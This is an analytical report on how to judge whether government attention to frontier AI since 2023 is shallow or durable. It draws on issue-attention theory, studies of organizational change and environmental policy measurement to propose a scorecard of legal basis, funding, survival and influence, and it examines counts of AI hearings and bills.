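# How to tell shallow from durable government attention to frontier AI

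## What would it mean for attention to frontier AI to be shallow or durable?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. According to Lawfare, AI was a side topic at the G7 summits of 2021 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about a year several governments had founded offices, signed declarations and issued orders with the most advanced models in mind.

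Britain moved early, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) trace the idea of a safety institute, a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, to these British developments. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries took part, as did technology executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The governments signed a declaration that singled out risks at the "frontier", including deliberate misuse and models that do not do what people intend.

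President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that told AI developers to share safety results with the government. An executive order is a presidential directive to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it alone, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025. During the Bletchley summit, the US also announced its own AI Safety Institute, which it placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Neither the British nor the American institute had any power to regulate. The European Union moved more slowly. Its AI Act existed in draft from April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024.

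### Attention and commitment

Attention is what a government says, hears and debates about an issue, whether or not anything binding follows. For example, President Jimmy Carter gave attention to hard times in the 1970s when he suggested that wasteful American lifestyles were partly to blame. The public resented the suggestion, according to CBS News.

A commitment is something a government can't drop without some effort or penalty, such as a law, a funded office or a legal duty. In the three years after the first Earth Day in 1970, Congress passed and President Richard Nixon signed several sweeping environmental statutes, including the Clean Air Act. Those statutes would remain in force even if a later president disliked them and stopped mentioning them.

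A commitment is durable if it remains in force, funded and in use after attention fades or the people who made it leave office. The environmental statutes met this test early, staying in force after oil prices pushed the country into recession in 1973 and the public lost interest. Even *All the Leaves Are Brown*, a Claremont Review of Books essay hostile to environmentalism, concedes that the movement's political and legal institutions are "too well established" for its ideas to go away soon. An office can meet only part of the definition, though, if it exists in law but has no money, or if it is funded but nobody acts on its findings.

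Shallow attention produces little that outlasts the burst of interest or the officials who led it. In October 1974, President Gerald Ford urged Americans to beat inflation through voluntary thrift and promoted a lapel button with the letters WIN, for "Whip Inflation Now". The campaign fizzled within months. Ford may well have been sincere, but the attention was shallow because it left little besides the buttons.

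### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how such bursts grow and fade comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that the American public rarely focuses on one domestic problem for long, even if it is serious and unsolved. He described interest as rising and falling through five stages, almost always in the same order.

In the *pre-problem stage*, some bad condition exists and a few experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second stage, *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, a dramatic event (Downs had the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 in mind) alerts the public, and politicians promise that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries. The third stage is *realizing the cost of significant progress*. People see that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from those who benefit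 from the cause of the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of Americans like their cars. The fourth stage is a *gradual decline of intense public interest*. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and many get bored. By then, another problem is usually entering the second stage.

Next comes the *post-problem stage*, which Downs described as a "twilight realm" of lesser attention and occasional revivals. The issue does not return to where it began, because the government may have created institutions and programmes during the enthusiastic phase, and these "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency of the War on Poverty, which was still operating when he wrote. Congress later replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981, but some of the programmes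 that the office started, such as Head Start for preschool children, outlived both agencies.

Frontier AI fits the cycle only loosely. Downs thought that problems tend to go through it when a minority suffers from them, when the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when nothing about the problem is exciting enough to hold an audience. In 2023 hardly anyone was yet suffering from a model that had escaped control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, described the existence of some risks as "contentious and polarising". Anton Leicht, a policy specialist who has written about the AI safety movement's political mistakes, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that regulation of future technology is likely to be unpopular because its costs come first and its benefits later. In Downs's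 cycle, that should bring an issue sooner to the stage where people recognise the costs of addressing it.

However, a problem that keeps growing can return to the agenda. Downs believed that conditions are usually at their worst before the public notices them, but AI models kept getting more capable after 2023, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

### What Peters and Hogwood found

Downs worked from his impression of the environmental issue, without quantitative data. Gupta (2015) reviews the studies that later tested his propositions. The useful test of what a burst of attention leaves behind is an old one by the political scientists B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood.

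*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counts 2,071 changes in US federal organization between March 1933 and July 1982, drawn from the government's official manual. It sorts them into initiations (a new organization), successions (one organization replaces another that had a similar purpose) and terminations (abolition with no replacement). Peters and Hogwood preferred these changes to budgets as a sign of political attention because a budget can grow through inertia, whereas somebody has to decide to create or close an office.

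Reorganization came in bursts. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which held between 29 percent (natural resources) and 67 percent (environment) of the area's events. To compare these peaks with public concern, Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Twelve of the policy areas appeared in the answers. Reorganization peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, in the decade after in four, and before public concern only in social welfare. The match was looser for new organizations alone, with five areas peaking in the same decade, four in the decade after, and three in the decade before.

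They then compared the years before and after each peak, where their data allowed it, and found that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. That number deserves only moderate trust because it rests on five policy areas, and their own table shows one of these, education, peaking in the 1970s, which leaves no later period to measure. It also counts events of any kind, so even the abolition of an office adds to the total. Still, it agrees with Downs's guess that an issue never quite returns to obscurity.

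The reasoning behind the number may be more useful than the number itself. Downs left it unclear whether a government acts before or after the public recognises the cost. Peters and Hogwood saw that the order matters a lot, because if the government acts first, programmes and agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct" are already in place when enthusiasm cools. The British government did act first on frontier AI, going from announcing a taskforce to launching an institute in seven months, before anyone had felt much of a cost. This is the main reason to think that a burst of attention as short as the one in 2023 could leave something lasting.

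A commitment can last without keeping its original form. In commerce and labour, successions made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s, as the government rebuilt what it had created during the New Deal. A new name or a revised mandate is therefore normal after a burst, and weak evidence that a commitment has ended. The study is less useful on timing, because it counts events by decade and everything that has happened to frontier AI policy since 2023 would fit inside one.

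### The dispute over the 2023 surge

Critics say that a small elite led the surge of attention and that it left little behind. Within months, Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist in Belfast, wrote in *AI Safety* that the new enthusiasm had come "at the behest of global governments and corporations", with little involvement from academic researchers. The AI Now Institute writes in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that, as power shifted towards deregulation, "any superficial consensus on guardrails has just as quickly fallen away".

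Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, brings the two charges together. He argues that safety advocates won in 2023 because they reached politicians who knew little about AI and were aware of it. Sunak is his chief example. Once politicians had views of their own, he says, the method stopped working, and the advocates had no voters to fall back on, partly because of an early "decision to be an elite movement". He writes of the "fleeting victories of 2023", but he also lists the British institute and its imitators among the surge's notable successes, so he does not claim that it left nothing. Nobody in this group quite asserts that the surge was shallow *because* an elite led it, so that stronger claim is a hypothesis.

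The technology secretary Michelle Donelan expressed the opposite view before the Bletchley summit had ended, praising "the lasting processes we have set in motion" in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers say such things at their own summits, so her praise proves nothing. Later assessments from outside count for more. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a new institutional model that seven more institutes followed within two years, but it also says that British policy later changed sharply. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, says that Britain "has already built the watchdog" that American technology executives now say they want.

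The warmest assessment, and one of the most recent, is *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It says the British institute has been "highly effective" and that its founding looks like "a more shrewd bet with each passing day". The paper adds the large qualification that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the goodwill of the firms it tests.

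So the case for durability is fairly strong for offices but weaker for laws. The obvious candidate among laws is the EU's AI Act, but its first draft came two years before the surge. Leicht credits safety advocates with pushing for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so at most part of the Act is a legacy of 2023. Either side of the dispute can cite the same essay, because Leicht finds no "sufficiently binding and lasting measures so far" but also calls the safety institutes the major positive lesson of the period. The two remarks are consistent because the first is about binding rules, while the safety institutes are institutions.

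### Who drove it, how long it lasted, what it left behind

These are separate questions, and a good deal of the dispute comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Much of the evidence suggests that those at the top, such as ministers and laboratory heads, drove the attention. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged the Bletchley summit a brief success for Sunak, but one "not likely to be much noticed by the electorate". But concern about AI reached well beyond these circles. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in each of 2022 and 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. The second survey took place in May and June 2023, months before Bletchley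 and the executive order, so those events cannot explain the rise.

But the officials were answering a question about AI in general, and it is easy to agree with a proposal. Leicht points out that safety rules poll well until pollsters ask people to rank their concerns, and then AI safety is "nowhere to be seen". The Gallup question measured how people rank their concerns. If he is right, governments founded offices for frontier AI before it ranked among the public's main concerns. That order was less common in Peters and Hogwood's data, where the creation of new organizations peaked before public concern in three of the twelve policy areas (economic policy, housing and social welfare). Their finding that institutions follow public concern therefore applies imperfectly to this case.

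High-level government interest in AI safety of the kind seen in 2023 lasted little more than a year. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* compares the "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, which the hosts called the "AI Action Summit" and where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In 2024, according to Lawfare, the G7 still discussed risks but now paired them with benefits. Interest has since returned, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of that September's news, includes the heading "AI safety has its moment". Downs expected this kind of revival for issues in his last stage.

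Neither answer shows which commitments outlasted the surge in attention. The British institute kept working while summit hosts were dropping the word "safety", so a fall in attention is poor evidence that a commitment has ended.

Attention that starts among elites can also last. The Wilson Quarterly calls the early American conservation movement "an elite, intellectual affair", and it was largely the work of federal scientists and planners around President Theodore Roosevelt. After William Howard Taft won the presidency in 1908, the movement met opposition from Congress, federal agencies and Taft himself. Its leaders took their case to the public through speeches, conferences and the press, and the public responded with enthusiasm. The movement lasted, but it did not stay elite. According to Leicht, AI safety advocates had not yet made that change by early 2025.

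## What makes an indicator of durable policy informative?

An indicator is an observable fact that people use as evidence that government attention is shallow or durable. The surge of attention in 2023 produced many possible indicators, including the Bletchley declaration, an American executive order, two new institutes and many speeches. By themselves, these are weak evidence of durable attention, because a government that was going to lose interest within a year could have produced most of them.

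An informative indicator should appear more often when government attention is durable than when it is shallow. It should be hard for a government to fake or reverse. It should also be observable before the outcome is known, and two people who score it separately should give it the same score.

### The likelihood ratio

The requirement that a fact be more common under durable attention can be written as a fraction, the likelihood ratio:

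P(indicator given durable) / P(indicator given shallow)

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a fact if attention is durable, divided by the chance of seeing it if attention is shallow. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the fact is useless as evidence, however impressive it looks. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the fact should change someone's mind.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government's attention is durable, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which convert back into a probability. The chances in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

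| What the observer sees | Chance if durable | Chance if shallow | Likelihood ratio | New probability of durable (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| No hearing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% |
| A funded statute | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10 | 81% |
| No funded statute | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 15% |

A hearing is weak evidence of durable attention, because legislators who will have forgotten about frontier AI by next year still hold hearings on it this year. A funded statute is strong evidence because shallow attention almost never produces one (the probability is 0.06 in this example), even though durable attention fails to produce one four times in ten. The absence of a hearing is more informative than a hearing, since a legislature with a lasting interest would nearly always have held at least one.

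Nobody can estimate the real probabilities for frontier AI, because that would take a long list of similar bursts of attention whose outcomes are already known. The ratio is still useful as a reason to ask, when a minister offers something as proof of commitment, how likely a government whose attention won't last would be to do the same.

It is also easy to multiply too many ratios together. Suppose a statute has a ratio of 10 and an office's budget has a ratio of 5. Multiplying the starting odds by both would raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 96 percent. But if the office has a budget because the statute requires one, the budget adds almost nothing once the statute is known, and the estimate should stay near the 81 percent that the statute alone gives. Indicators of government commitment tend to be linked in this way, so they can rarely be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

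### Cost, timing and agreement between coders

Acts that take little effort or money are poor indicators because governments with shallow attention perform them too. How hard an act is to undo also matters. A summit takes months of work and a good deal of money, but the host can easily drop the subject the next day. An executive order requires legal drafting, but revoking it takes only a signature. A statute is a better indicator because it is slow to pass and usually slow to repeal.

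An indicator can also lose its value once governments know they are being scored on it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings, for example, compared how easy countries made it to run a company, until the Bank discontinued them in 2021 after a scandal. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) cites a count of 3,057 sets of reforms that the rankings in some way inspired or triggered after 2006. Some of those reforms were presumably good, but a country that changes a rule to climb a ranking gives weaker evidence of its intentions than one that makes the same change without a ranking to climb.

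Coders who know whether an institute lasted will tend to read its founding documents in that light, finding them firm and well designed if it survived and vague if it closed. The remedy is to score the indicators as of a checkpoint date, using only what was known by then. Some indicators suit this better than others. Anyone can look up an office's legal basis on the day it opens, but evidence that the office changed a decision may take years to appear.

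An indicator is more informative when different coders would score the same case the same way. Radaelli and Rangoni describe a well-known framework from international law that grades arrangements by how far they bind states, how precise their rules are, and how much authority they delegate to third parties. Researchers who applied it reached conflicting conclusions about the same bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Court of Justice, depending on which of these qualities they weighted most and how they measured it. Coders would disagree much more about ministers' "seriousness" about AI. A rule such as "a law in force names the office" leaves less room for disagreement, even if it misses some of what matters.

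### Survival and direction

Survival is not a useful indicator of durable policy, because remaining in force is part of what *durable* means. Someone who argues that the 2023 commitment was durable because the institute still exists in 2026 is only repeating the definition. The likelihood ratio would be enormous but worthless as evidence, because it would come from the meaning of the word rather than from anything governments do.

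Dating both the evidence and the outcome solves this problem. If an office survives a change of government in 2025, an analyst can use that fact in 2026 to predict whether the office will still be open in 2029. How reliable the prediction is depends on what the office has been through, and research on agency termination can help to judge this. Surviving three months under a hostile successor is stronger evidence than surviving three comfortable years under the minister who founded the office, though the successor may just not have got around to closing it.

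An office can also last while its purpose changes. A government could keep its safety institute open with the same staff and budget, but have it promote exports of domestic AI models instead of looking for dangerous capabilities. A coder who records only whether the office exists would still give it the highest score. In February 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A new name is weak evidence that the work has changed, so the coder has to compare what the office did before with what it does now.

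Political scientists who study environmental policy have faced the same problem. *Measuring environmental policy change* (2011), a working paper by Christoph Knill, Kai Schulze and Jale Tosun, separates *expansion* from *dismantling* and points out that both can happen at once. A country may introduce several new instruments while loosening the emission limits in existing ones. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a government obliged by international law to pass a new rule compensates the companies that lose from it by easing their other burdens.

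A government can also dismantle a policy without making any decision. Radaelli and Rangoni give the example of social benefits that are not raised in line with inflation, which remain in law but lose value every year. An AI testing office with a flat budget would similarly be able to do less testing if the cost of testing rose.

Existence and direction therefore need separate scores. Averaging them would be worse than leaving one out, because a thriving office that now serves a different purpose would get the same score as a half-closed office that still serves its original one.

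### What environmental researchers count

Economists have measured regulation by counting pages in the US Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. This measure is crude because a single page can contain an outright ban.

*Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2012) uses a finer measure to study clean air rules in 24 advanced democracies from 1976 to 2003. It separates *density*, the number of policies and instruments in a field, from *intensity*, which is how strict the instruments are and how many people, companies or activities they cover. Adopting a fifth rule on sulphur dioxide increases density, while halving the sulphur dioxide a power station may emit increases intensity.

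Their 2011 working paper lists twenty targets, such as the lead content of gasoline and nitrogen oxide emissions from large coal plants, and twelve kinds of instrument, from bans and taxes to voluntary agreements. Each time a target or instrument is introduced, tightened or broadened counts as one expansion, and each time one is abolished, loosened or narrowed counts as one dismantling. A small tightening therefore counts as much as a drastic one, which Knill and colleagues accept because they see no good way to compare the level of a tax with the level of an emission limit. Dismantling was rare, and both measures rose throughout the period.

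On this evidence, a count of rules still has some use. Density and intensity were so closely correlated that the working paper tests them in separate statistical models. It suggests that the two might rise together in a new field because, where no rules exist, almost any law increases both. Frontier AI is a new field in this sense, so a count of laws may be a better measure now than it will be in twenty years. But the argument applies only to laws that a legislature has passed, and most bills never pass.

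The results for air quality are less encouraging. In the working paper's first set of models, more intense regulation was associated with lower emissions, relative to the size of the economy, of all three pollutants studied. Having more rules was associated with lower emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but had no statistically significant link to carbon dioxide. The published article concludes that changes in clean air rules "cannot be unconditionally associated" with changes in emissions. Researchers therefore have to measure rules and outcomes separately, rather than treat a change in rules as proof of a change in outcomes. The results don't show that the rules failed, because many other things affect emissions, such as economic growth and industry's share of the economy.

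Later work also considered whether a government has the capacity to carry out a policy. According to Radaelli and Rangoni, Knill and Michael Bauer revised the scheme to include *formal intensity*, which covers such things as whether an agency has the money, staff and organization to enforce a rule. This lets researchers detect when a government leaves a law unchanged but underfunds or understaffs the agency that enforces it. *Measuring climate change adaptation policy output* proposes an index with two main dimensions, one of which consists of strategic plans and administrative capacity.

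Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, weight each policy instrument by its content instead of counting all instruments equally. An earlier manuscript of the article forms a chapter of Sewerin's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Climate Politics* (2013), and sets out the method. It covers 175 instruments in the energy supply of Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2010, and scores each one from 0 to 1 on six features:

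- *Objectives*: how ambitious the instrument's target is.
- *Scope*: how many groups and energy sources it covers.
- *Integration*: whether it belongs to a wider package of policies.
- *Budget*: how much public money it commits or how large a financial burden it imposes.
- *Implementation*: whether a single agency is responsible and has explicit rules and sanctions.
- *Monitoring*: whether the original design provides for checks on results.

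The manuscript treats these features as signs of political commitment because they provoke opposition. A large budget or a wide scope creates losers, who lobby against it. If an instrument keeps its money and scope despite that lobbying, its supporters must have wanted it enough to accept the political consequences. By the same reasoning, a safety institute's budget is better evidence of commitment if a finance ministry fought it and lost than if nobody noticed it.

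But an index of ambition does not measure durability, because even a voluntary promise can get a decent score. The German government's voluntary agreement with industry in 2000 received 0.66 for its objectives because its target amounted to about two-thirds of the benchmark, which was an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Britain's emissions trading scheme of 2002, also voluntary, received 0.31 for scope because it covered only industry and energy efficiency. Legal basis is not one of the six features, although the implementation score does reward sanctions.

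The coding procedure is worth borrowing, though coders would do better to write down their own scores before discussing them. Each of the three authors coded one country and checked the other two, and they settled disagreements in a group discussion. This produced a single agreed score, but group discussions also favour the most confident person in the room. Recording the initial scores would let readers see how often the rule left room for doubt.

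*Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) combines the depth and breadth of climate policies in 35 major emitters from 1990 to 2020 and reports a global rise in ambition after the Paris Agreement. Like the earlier measures, it tracks how much policy governments adopted rather than how likely they were to keep it.

Research on net-zero targets, which are promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance what remains, deals more directly with whether to believe a government. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, 2023) rated confidence in each national target as higher, lower or much lower. The rating depended on whether the target was legally binding, whether it had a credible plan for carrying it out, and whether the country's current policies already put emissions on a downward path over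 the next decade. The European Union met all three criteria and received the higher rating, which a weak result on any one of them would have lowered.

About 90 percent of the targets received one of the two lower ratings. Rogelj and colleagues projected global warming under different assumptions about which targets countries would meet. Their median estimate for 2100 was 2.6°C under current policies alone, 2.4°C if countries also met the higher-confidence targets, and 1.9°C if they met every net-zero target. The half-degree difference between the last two estimates, which is very large in this context, depended on targets that the researchers had reason to doubt.

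Legally binding targets are a form of "insurance against political turnover", according to the net-zero paper covered in CarbonCopy's news report *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate*. This is the main argument for giving legal basis its own row in a scorecard. The paper also says that neither a law nor a plan guarantees that a country will meet its target, and its ratings support this. CarbonCopy reports that 12 of the 35 policies were legally binding. If only about a tenth of the targets earned the higher rating, most of those 12 must have fallen short on their plans or on near-term emissions.

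Nobody knows yet whether the ratings predict anything, and a scorecard for frontier AI would have the same weakness. It will take decades to find out whether countries with the higher rating keep their promises more often. India's target date, for example, is 2070. Until then, the three criteria are supported by good reasons but not by a track record.

### After a law passes

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave a reason to distrust even statutes. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that most people experience politics as spectators and often get reassurance from it. When a legislature passes a law to restrain monopolies or utility companies, the public concludes that someone is dealing with the problem, and interest fades. Meanwhile, the organized groups the law was supposed to restrain stay involved in how officials apply it and frequently end up with most of the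 practical benefits.

Downs thought people lose interest because of costs and boredom, whereas Edelman thought they lose interest because the government appears to have acted. If Edelman is right, the ceremony around a new law or institute is no evidence that it will matter, and may even be a sign that it won't.

Edelman's argument also affects the invented example. The funded statute had a ratio of 10 because we assumed that shallow attention would produce one only 6 times in 100. Suppose instead that legislatures often pass laws mainly to reassure people, so that the chance is 30 in 100. The ratio falls to 2, and the same statute raises the estimate from 30 percent to 46 percent instead of 81 percent. The example specified a *funded* statute because symbolic laws are easier to pass if they provide no money and impose no enforceable duties. A coder should therefore check for both funding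 and enforceable duties.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, compared how American reforms meant to serve the general public over narrower interests fared after they passed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Economists admired it, but the people who gained were scattered and had little reason to defend it, and Congress spent the following years putting tax breaks back. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, has lasted much better. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered the market, and the agency that used to set fares closed. By then, some of the industry's most powerful companies had arranged their business around the new rules, and going back would have been expensive for them.

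In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts when organized groups come to depend on it. They invest money, hire people or change their plans on the assumption that it will stay, and then fight to keep it. Head Start is a plausible example, since it had parents, teachers and local organizations that would notice if it disappeared.

A safety institute is more likely to last if people outside it would lose something when it closed. An AI company might have built its release schedule around the institute's tests, a defence ministry might rely on its assessments, or university researchers might depend on its grants. If only the staff and a few sympathetic commentators would object, the institute is in a weak position, however good its work is. Dependence is evidence about how long a policy will last, not about its merits. Sewerin's thesis notes, in its discussion of policy feedback, that supporters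 can keep even malfunctioning instruments in place.

### A scorecard for frontier AI

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) scored government action on AI in a way that comes close to what is needed here. They wanted to show that governments could do much more to gather evidence about AI risks, so they listed fifteen policies that would help, such as a government institute, registration of advanced models, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They marked each policy as present, partly present or absent in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US, with an asterisk for proposals that had not become law.

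The table records only whether a measure existed in February 2025, not its budget, staff, survival or influence on decisions. The American institute has a full tick, for example, although Casper and colleagues note in the accompanying text that it might be shut down after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Of the fifteen policies, Britain scores only on the institute, while the EU has nine in full. These scores fairly reflect how much each had adopted, but they would be a poor guide to which was likely to keep its policies, and the table was not designed for that purpose.

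The scorecard below is a proposal rather than an established index. Its criteria of money and capacity come from the environmental measures, legal basis from the net-zero ratings, and influence from Edelman's and Patashnik's warnings about what happens after a law passes. The cut-offs, such as twelve months, are matters of judgement on which others might reasonably differ.

A coder picks one commitment, such as an institute or a law, and one checkpoint, then scores five indicators from 0 to 2. The coder scores hearings and bills for the legislature as a whole, not just for that commitment. If a law has no office of its own, the coder looks at the funding and staff of the body that enforces it. A change of government means a new head of government from a different party or, for the EU, a new European Commission. Two coders should score each case separately and record their scores before discussing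 them.

Survival gets a second mark for direction: *kept* if the commitment still serves its original purpose, *altered* if its purpose has shifted, and *reversed* if it now works against its original purpose. The survival score should be used only to help predict what happens after the checkpoint.

Dependence does not have its own row because coders would struggle to agree on who relies on an office and how much. They will record part of it in the influence row, when a company or ministry has changed its plans because of an office's work.

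The scores should stay separate. Adding them into a total out of ten would make a bill that passes one chamber worth as much as a law in force, and it would count a statute and the budget that follows from it as two independent pieces of evidence. Five separate scores are less convenient than a total, but they show where a commitment is strong and where it is weak.

| Indicator | What to count | Scoring rule | Likeliest way of misleading |
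|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and bills | Legislative hearings and bills mainly about frontier AI in the past twelve months | **0:** none. **1:** hearings or bills, but no bill has passed a chamber. **2:** at least one bill has passed a chamber. | Legislators can hold hearings and introduce bills for publicity, knowing that nothing will become law. |
| Legal basis | The strongest legal instrument behind the commitment | **0:** a speech, declaration or voluntary agreement. **1:** an executive order or ministerial decision that a successor can withdraw alone. **2:** a law in force that names the office or the duty. | The law may lack money, clear duties or enforcement. |
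| Money and staff | Money set aside for the commitment and people in post, not sums or posts announced | **0:** no money or staff of its own. **1:** some, but for one budget year only, or after a cut in real terms. **2:** its own money in two successive budgets with no real-terms cut, and staff in post. | Governments can announce the same money twice, and a large one-off purchase of computing power can look like steady funding. |
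| Survival | Whether the commitment is still in operation, and what it has outlasted | **0:** ended. **1:** in operation, but under the government that made it or less than twelve months after a change of government. **2:** in operation at least twelve months after a change of government. **Direction, marked separately:** kept, altered or reversed. | An old name can hide a new purpose, and a new name can hide an unchanged one. |
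| Influence | Decisions by governments or companies in the past twelve months that outsiders can trace to the commitment | **0:** none on record. **1:** a decision-maker cites the office's findings or the law, but there is no sign of a changed course. **2:** the record shows that someone changed, delayed or stopped something because of it. | Offices and companies both benefit from claiming influence, while some real influence stays confidential. |

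## What do counts of hearings and bills measure?

Hearings and bills are the easiest row of the scorecard to fill in, because legislatures publish searchable records of both. But most published counts cover AI in general, so the number of AI bills could double in a year without any new bills on frontier AI.

### How researchers count

The older method has people read the records. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started the Policy Agendas Project in the 1990s, and its coders assign each US congressional hearing since 1946 to one subtopic from a list of more than 200. This allows comparisons across decades, and a hearing on farm subsidies isn't counted as an AI hearing just because one witness mentioned robots. But the list predates AI as a policy issue. A hearing on chatbots would probably go under computers, one on autonomous weapons under defence, and one on hiring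 software under labour, so no single category would show how much attention AI received.

The alternative is to search for keywords, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) does for its annual AI Index. For the *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), analysts at Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, collected every bill, committee report and Congressional Research Service report that contained at least one of a dozen AI keywords. Separately, the McKinsey Global Institute searched debate records from several countries for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

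A bill is counted if it mentions AI even once. A thousand-page defence bill that mentions AI in a clause about aircraft maintenance adds one to the total, as does a bill entirely about testing frontier models. Suppose 200 bills are counted in one year, and ten of them are about frontier AI. If the next year is the same except that members add a sentence on AI to 50 farm, health and transport bills, the count rises by 25 percent while the number of bills about frontier AI stays at ten.

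Keyword searches also miss relevant remarks. McKinsey left out the abbreviations "AI" and "ML", so a member who spoke for ten minutes about "frontier AI" or "superintelligence" without saying "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" was not counted.

The debate counts are not comparable between countries either. McKinsey counted each event in the US Congressional Record once, however many people mentioned AI during it, but counted each speaker's remark separately in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament. A debate in which twelve members of the House of Lords mention AI would add at least twelve to the British total, while the same debate in the US Senate would add one to the American total.

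Mentions of AI can also surge for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. Zhang and colleagues called the Congress of 2019 and 2020, which ended about two years before ChatGPT's release, "the most AI-focused congressional session in history" because mentions had more than tripled since the previous one.

### The figures from 2022 to 2026

According to Hatz and colleagues, members of Congress introduced 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, but few became law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, more than any other G20 country passed. The report ranks only countries and leaves out the EU, whose AI Act would count as just one law.

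Stanford HAI counts witnesses at congressional AI hearings, so a hearing with eight witnesses counts eight times as much as a hearing with one. The number of witnesses rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. Part of the measured growth in congressional attention therefore comes from companies testifying more often.

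State legislatures have been much busier. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a web summary of the Index's 2025 edition, counts 49 state AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and the 2026 edition counts 150 in 2025. *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* puts the number of bills proposed in 2024 at 629. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counts more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 new laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted more than 100 further laws by 1 July 2026.

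A dash in the table means that none of these sources gives a figure.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 88 | 181 | – | – | – |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| AI bills introduced in the states | – | 191 | 629 | over 1,000 | – |
| State AI laws, Stanford HAI's count | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
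| State AI laws, other counts | – | 14 | – | about 100 | over 100 by 1 July |

In the two rows for state laws, Hatz and colleagues count 14 for 2023 and Stanford HAI counts 49. Stanford HAI counts any law whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it includes laws on other subjects and omits a law that uses only the term "automated decision systems". Neither total is wrong, but anyone who took the first year from one row and the second from the other would find a trend that didn't exist.

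None of these series separates frontier AI from other AI. The closest is Stanford HAI's breakdown of witnesses by subject, in which general AI governance comes first with 113 witnesses from 2017 to 2025 and national security second with 74. Either category could include testimony about dangerous models, but both also cover many other topics. The 2025 tally of state laws counts equally California's SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, and a Montana law that protects people's right to use computing power and limits what the state may restrict.

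There is also some evidence that attention to AI in general can stay high while attention to frontier risks falls. In 2025, when high-level interest in AI safety was low, Congress still heard from more than five times as many AI witnesses as in 2022. Someone using the witness count to track attention to frontier risks would have missed most of the decline.

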